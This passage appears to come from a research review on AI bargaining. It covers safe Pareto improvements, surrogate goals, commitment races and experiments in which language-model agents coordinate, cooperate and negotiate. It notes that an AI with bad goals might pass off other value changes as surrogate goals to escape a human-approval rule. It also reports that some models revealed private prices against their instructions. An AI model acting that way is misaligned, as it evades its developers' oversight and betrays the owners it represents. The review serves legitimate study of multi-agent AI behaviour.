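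DiGiovanni describes two conditions that a cautious counterpart might insist on. Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the counterpart had not joined the arrangement. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not join.

An agent that demands 60% of a resource from everyone satisfies participation independence. If it would have demanded only 50% had it known that a clash would be costly, it violates foreknowledge independence. When such an agent meets a counterpart that does not renegotiate, the extra 10% makes a real conflict more likely, even though the arrangement is meant to reduce conflict. Foreknowledge independence is much harder to verify, because an agent's code does not show what its owner would have chosen under other circumstances. Researchers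 have not settled whether counterparts need to insist on it.

### Early commitments may shut the option out

Safe Pareto improvements require agents that can bind themselves, but this ability can also create the conflicts that the improvements are meant to soften. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may commit before seeing the other's commitment, and their demands then add up to 120%. Each could promise to back down if the demands turned out to be incompatible, but might prefer an unconditional commitment for fear that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more.

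An agent that has already locked in "demand 60% and fight if refused" may be unable to adopt a renegotiation program later. Even sensible safety rules could block measures that limit the damage. A developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. Adopting a surrogate goal is a change of values, so if a conflict left no humans able to approve it, the AI could not adopt one, even if that was the best way to limit further harm. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for this narrow case. The exception would need careful wording, because an AI with bad goals could try to describe other changes to its values as surrogate goals.

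Surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before deciding what to demand will take threats against that goal seriously, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. But if its owner sets the demands first, knowing that threats will later target the surrogate goal instead of what the owner cares about, the owner can demand more at little risk.

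The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. It also wants to compile a checklist of decisions that could rule out safe Pareto improvements later. The center estimates that only about two and a half full-time researchers in total work on any of this.

### Why compare with that default?

The case for an improvement depends on the default it is compared with. In the patent example, the new instructions are at least as good for both companies as telling the agents to play the original game, however the agents play it. But the companies could give many other instructions. If the first company expected the second company's agent to yield, it might do better still by telling its own agent never to give way. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements, because showing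 that an option beats the default does not show that a party should choose it over everything else.

DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by not relying on any particular default. Their method adds a willingness to renegotiate to whatever program a party was going to submit, even one that never gives way. The party then has no better option outside the comparison, as long as the other side does not respond by bargaining harder. The assumption about punishment becomes even more important because it now has to hold for every program a party might seriously consider.

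## How do language-model agents choose among cooperative outcomes?

Many companies now let language models negotiate for them, usually without telling the model which bargaining rule to follow. To reach a good outcome, the model may have to pick the same option as another agent, cooperate when defecting would benefit it more, or agree on how to divide a gain. A model can be good at one of these and bad at another, and most experiments test them one at a time.

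*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), an early benchmark by Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, changed the board game Diplomacy so that countries earn points by keeping fewer armies than they could support. Every country can gain if all of them disarm, but they can do so on many different terms, some of which favour one country over another. The language models of the time reached high total welfare when they played each other, but a more aggressive player could exploit them.

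### Matching another agent without talking

When two people are offered a prize for naming the same number between 1 and 100, they often both say 1, 50 or 100, although any match would win the same prize. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options *focal points* because they stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, looked for focal points in more than 20 models. They used 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The instructions were to pick any answer, guess what someone else would pick, or try to match a partner. The score is the probability that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. If six of ten players choose one of five options and one player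 chooses each of the other four, the probability is (6 × 5)/(10 × 9), or one third, and the score is 1.67.

When told just to pick an option, the models matched each other more often than people did. When the goal was to match, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People used cultural associations that the models missed, while the models tended to choose options that were central in some way. More reasoning did not help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote a long analysis and then chose something arbitrary, such as the first option in a shuffled list. Asking for the answer most culturally relevant to humans brought the models up to the human level or above it on both sets. Models from the same family also matched more often than models from different families, which is a disadvantage for owners who buy from different developers.

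The same study included a game with some conflict of interest, the Bargaining Table. Each of two players privately assigns every disk on a board to itself or to the other player. If they agree on who gets a disk, that player receives its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. With eight disks, there are 256 ways to agree completely, and each is a Nash equilibrium.

Aharon and colleagues paired two sizes of GPT-oss with choices that students had made in an earlier experiment. The table gives average scores.

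| Instruction to the model | Smaller model | Its human partner | Larger model | Its human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 28.5 | 18.8 | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| **Be greedy** | 25.3 | 15.0 | 27.3 | 31.5 |
| **Be cooperative** | 29.9 | 18.1 | 29.1 | 32.9 |
| **Choose what stands out to people** | 24.3 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 33.3 |

The models' results were closest to those of a simple strategy that gives each disk to the nearer player. Telling a model to be greedy lowered its score, because it claimed more disks that the human had also claimed. The larger model scored only slightly higher than the smaller one, but its partner scored far higher and the pair wasted less. However, the human choices had been recorded beforehand, so the human players could not hold out against the model or learn to exploit it.

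### When the players prefer different matches

Bach or Stravinsky, also called Battle of the Sexes, is a better test of bargaining. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, whereas people usually settle into taking turns. GPT-4 coordinated much better when the researchers told it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

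Newer models do better, but their results still vary by model and by game. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model against each other in seven types of game. It used a scale where 1 is the best joint outcome and a negative score is worse than the Nash equilibrium used for comparison. A Gemini model scored 1 in five of the seven games. GPT-5.6 scored between 0.86 and 1 in four games, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game and Battle of the Sexes. Some of the open-weight models scored clearly below zero in Battle of the Sexes, and larger ones were not reliably better.

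*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. One of the games is a Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of (10, 7) for one match, (7, 10) for the other and (0, 0) for a mismatch. Across six coordination games, the models matched between 62% and 85% of the time, and the developer made little difference. Two players choosing at random would match half the time in a game with two options.

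That result is hard to apply to bargaining. The average mixes Battle of the Sexes with games with no conflict over which match to choose, and with matching pennies, in which one player wins by *not* matching. Only 16 of the models, mostly cheap ones, played each other. The nine stronger models faced scripted opponents that always chose one option or alternated between the two, and an agent can match such a script once it notices the pattern.

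When different models play each other, the seat each is assigned may decide whose preferred outcome they settle on. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, 11 of 12 pairings in Battle of the Sexes settled mostly or entirely on the outcome that the player in seat A preferred, and swapping the models between seats did not change this. The player in seat B gave way even though its instructions correctly stated that matching on the other option would give it a higher payoff. Seat A's preferred option was also listed first, so the models may have been following the order of the options instead of the seats. Either cue leads the agents to an efficient outcome but gives an advantage to whoever writes the description of the game.

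### Messages do not always help

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, let agents exchange one message each before every choice. They used the same Battle of the Sexes payoffs as Affonso and ran the games in English, Arabic and Vietnamese with GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model played only against copies of itself, and the researchers told each copy to be either cooperative or selfish.

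Pairs of GPT-4o agents playing without messages mismatched almost every time at first, but improved to moderate coordination over ten rounds. When they could exchange messages, they improved only slightly and ended up coordinating less well. Llama agents improved a little over the ten rounds without messages and got slightly worse with them. The effect of messages also depended on the language. Llama earned as much or more with messages in Vietnamese, but often slightly less in English and Arabic, especially in single-round games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, messages helped Llama in Arabic and in most of the English games, and usually made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative.

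Each setting had only ten runs and the uncertainty was large, so the differences between languages may not be real. Messages did not clearly help, which is surprising because one agent could have proposed taking turns. One message each may be too few to reach an agreement, because both agents can offer to give way at the same time and fail to coordinate again. Both models are also old. The agents in Project Deal, which had no limit on how long they could talk, did not have this trouble when closing sales.

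### Cooperating when defection pays

Affonso's collection also includes ten games that test cooperation, among them four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In these games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5%. People cooperate in about 37% of single-round Prisoner's Dilemmas.

A model's developer mattered more than its size, but developers were not consistent over time. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations of OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash. A company that upgrades its agent could therefore unintentionally make it negotiate very differently. The gap between the extremes is less certain than it looks, because Opus 4.6 played only scripted opponents while GPT-5 Nano also played other models. The choice of opponents matters because Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of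 the time after its partner cooperated, but less than 5% of the time after its partner defected.

The models also differed in how they behaved when they knew the game was about to end. Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last of the ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine but never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. The two models would look much more alike if the results covered only the first nine rounds.

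Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told agents to maximise their own points and put them in single encounters. The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played four games:

- In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0.
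- In the *Traveler's Dilemma*, each names a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. Undercutting pays at every step, down to $2.
- In the *Trust Game*, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing gives each 10, but the second player gets 20 if it keeps everything.
- In the *Public Goods Game*, three players decide whether to contribute to a pool that benefits all of them.

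All the newer models defected, in most cases every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games but contributed only about 20% of the time in the Public Goods Game.

### Mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish agent. The simplest was to repeat the game, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, so that a game lasted five rounds on average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that always cooperate can then expect 10 points each. An agent that defects in the first round can expect only 7 if its partner defects from then on, with 3 points from the first round and 4 from the rest. In a second arrangement, agents changed partners every round but could see what each new partner had done recently.

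A *mediator* in this study is a trusted third party that acts for any player who delegates its decision, unlike the mediators described earlier, which recommended actions or paid for them. A good mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than choosing for oneself. If the partner delegates, a player gets 2 by also delegating but only 1 by defecting. If the partner does not delegate, delegating gives the same payoff as defecting.

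A *contract* is an agreement between players to make payments to each other that depend on what they do. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. The defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1 and the cooperator's rises from 0 to 2, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

The agents wrote the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, and the group chose among the proposals by *approval voting*, in which each agent votes for every proposal it finds acceptable and the proposal with the most votes wins. A random draw broke ties. Each agent then decided whether to use the winning proposal, by delegating to the mediator or accepting the contract. The vote is a way to select an outcome, much like the overlapping lists of acceptable rules in the work on norm-adaptive agents.

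The table gives average payoffs over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the averages after better-scoring models had displaced the others.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After competition |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation, with the partner's own record** | 0.32 | – |
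| **Reputation, with the records of past partners too** | 0.23 | – |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that every arrangement in the table except the first can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, although the proof for reputation requires the fuller records. The large differences therefore come from the models' behaviour. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium in each case, so the agents still have to reach the cooperative one.

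Reputation worked worst. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history, and giving them more information about past partners reduced cooperation further. They may have struggled to judge whether an earlier defection was a justified punishment. This is discouraging for markets where agents rarely meet the same partner twice.

Contracts did better than mediators mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when delegating was clearly the best choice. The proposed mediators were usually sound, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, 80% to 89% of them made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. Because the agents voted on the proposals, one good proposal was usually enough for the whole group.

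In three of the four games, the players have the same payoffs and an obvious target, so two well-designed contracts will usually lead to the same result. The Trust Game, however, poses a real bargaining problem, because a contract could in principle divide its largest total payoff, 20, in any way that leaves both players with more than the 4 they each get from mutual defection. It was one of the harder games, and contracts from every model except Claude made cooperation an equilibrium only 50% to 67% of the time.

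Scores under contracts averaged 0.80 but also varied widely between models. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56 and GPT-4o scored 0.45. Some agents either negotiated better payments or took advantage of generous partners. Tewolde and colleagues note that Claude was sometimes too nice under contracts.

### What happens when owners switch to better agents

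The last column of the table comes from a simulation of owners switching models. It starts with equal numbers of each model and runs for 1,000 steps. At each step, models that score above the current average become more common and those that score below it become rarer.

Without any special arrangement, this competition removed the little cooperation there was, because GPT-4o's generosity only helped the others. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the competition raised payoffs almost to the maximum. Under those arrangements, selfish owners who choose the agents that earn the most would end up with cooperative ones.

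Some of that improvement comes from having fewer difficult partners. Claude did better under contracts once GPT-4o and Qwen, which occasionally defected, had become rare. A model's early success also didn't always last. In the Public Goods Game with contracts, Qwen had the second-highest score in the mixed population but the second-lowest at the end. Weak agents may not disappear as readily from real markets, because a cheap or outdated agent can stay in use for years. The simulation also uses payoffs averaged over only three runs of each combination of models, and it cannot include new models or agents that owners have trained to exploit the survivors.

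### Dividing the gains

In Affonso's negotiation games, a model's cooperation rate did not predict how much it demanded. The models' average demands against each other were between 32% and 51% of the total. In one of these games, two players each demand a share of 100 tokens. Both get what they demanded if the demands total 100 or less, and otherwise neither gets anything. Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 tokens. Demands this low are safe, but two agents making them would leave at least 18 tokens unclaimed.

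Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product was. The researchers compared the results with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side plays its best strategy and updates its beliefs from the other side's offers.

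The agents agreed in 98.9% of cases, and their deals captured 95.4% of the maximum joint profit. But they took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium, and when delay was costly this used up 21% to 34% of the possible profit. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

How the agents split the profit depended heavily on which company had developed them. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got 40% of the profit on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Shares varied similarly when different developers' best models negotiated with each other. Gemini got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Qwen got only 27% as a seller, although it was one of the more capable models. Among models from the same developer, the stronger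 one usually got more. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against a GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%.

The agents' shares depended most on how patient the researchers told each agent to be, which accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment was designed to produce. This fits Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, in which the more patient side gets more. But a company can tell its agent to act more patient than the company is, and Liang and Xu found that choosing this setting well raised the owner's profit. If both sides do this, they may wait longer for the same deal.

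Smaller studies found that some models conceded too much. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people negotiating a sale agreed on about $230,000, the middle of the range both sides could accept. GPT-4.1-mini tended to settle at $225,000, the least the seller would take, whichever side it represented. Some of the small OpenAI models also revealed the seller's lowest price early on, against their instructions. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that GPT-4o agents could gain as much as people did. The agents made offers the other side would readily accept, while people held out for trades they considered fair. Agents that bargain this way do less well against an agent that has learned to ask for more.

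Better rules for the conversation can prevent some failures. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) made agents exchange offers in a fixed format, which raised the rate of agreement from about 97% to 100% for one model and from 93.3% to 100% for another. They also ran an auction in which bidding one's true value is always the best strategy. One model bid its true value in all 30 trials. The other did so in only one, although its bids were usually close to its true value. A rule that rewards honest reports, as Clifton and Riché suggested for agents that need to know each other's payoffs, would therefore not guarantee that a language model reports honestly.

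### Agents that trade for real owners

In almost all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the instructions for both sides, and nobody gained or lost anything real. Affonso, Tewolde and colleagues, and Liang and Xu had models from different developers interact, which is a fair test of whether separately trained agents work together. But separate owners would also choose their own instructions, keep information private and switch agents when they lost.

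| Study | Who met whom | Whose interests were at stake |
|---|---|---|
| ***Do LLMs Beat Nash?*** | Copies of one model | Nobody's |
| **Buscemi and colleagues** | Copies of one model, some told to be selfish | Nobody's |
| **Aharon and colleagues, Bargaining Table** | One model and recorded human choices | Nobody's |
| **Affonso** | 16 models with each other, 9 with scripted opponents | Nobody's |
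| **Tewolde and colleagues** | Every combination of six models | Nobody's |
| **Liang and Xu** | Copies, and models from different developers | Imaginary companies' |
| **Anthropic, Project Deal** | Two models from one developer | 69 employees' |

In Project Deal, by contrast, the agents represented real people. Anthropic interviewed each participating employee for less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell. In two of the four parallel markets, each participant was equally likely to be represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers, but $18.63 from Opus buyers.

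The owners did not notice that Haiku bargained worse for them than Opus. They rated the fairness of individual deals at 4.05 when Opus represented them and 4.06 when Haiku did, on a scale where 4 is perfectly balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Owners who cannot tell that their agents bargain badly have no reason to replace them, so the competition that Tewolde and colleagues simulated might work slowly or not at all.

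In Anthropic's experiment with its employees, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to its sales or to the prices it paid. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. By contrast, Liang and Xu describe a competition in which 286 people wrote instructions for agents that then held 182,812 negotiations with one another. The organisers, Vaccaro and colleagues, identified the strategy in the instructions as a central influence on the results. The competitors presumably put more work into their instructions than Anthropic's employees did in a short interview. The agents also represented different people who were each trying to win, so the competition resembles separate ownership more closely than most laboratory tests do.

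### Which bargaining rule do the models follow?

None of these studies identifies a bargaining rule that language models follow, and several could not have identified one whatever the agents did. In a Battle of the Sexes that pays (10, 7) or (7, 10), both matching outcomes have the same total, and every rule that treats the players alike accepts a fair coin flip or equal turns. A pair of agents that alternated perfectly could be following any of these rules. In the Bargaining Table, every complete agreement has the same total, so the utilitarian rule ranks them equally. Albayaydh and Zhao measured efficiency by total value, which shows whether agents wasted value but not why they divided it as they did. In a simple sale, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian and equal-loss rules all select the middle price, so the people in *LLM Rationalis?* could have been using any of the four. A model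 that settles at the seller's lowest price is using none of them.

Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, compare the divisions proposed by a diffusion model with the Nash solution. The model starts from random numbers and gradually refines them into a proposed division. In the last steps, the system pushes the proposal towards a larger product of gains and away from any result that leaves a party worse off than without a deal. It scored 99.45% of the ideal on artificial problems, 88.67% on one collection of human negotiations and 54.24% on another. An arbitrator might use such a tool to suggest a settlement, but it is not a language model and does not negotiate, so its results are not evidence about what two language models would agree on by themselves.

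The negotiation results give some reason to doubt that the models follow a consistent rule. OpenAI's, Google's and Alibaba's models divided the same profits very differently, so they cannot all have been applying the same rule to the payoffs. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Its agents negotiated over several issues at once, and some were told what the other side valued. These agents understood the information and referred to it early in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals. Agents often gave the other side something it wanted without asking for something valuable in return, and the final agreements depended mostly on the opening offers. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession made individual offers look more strategic but did not make the final deals more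 efficient.

If the opening offer affects the outcome more than the payoffs do, two owners could both instruct their agents to seek the Nash bargaining solution and still get a deal determined by that offer.
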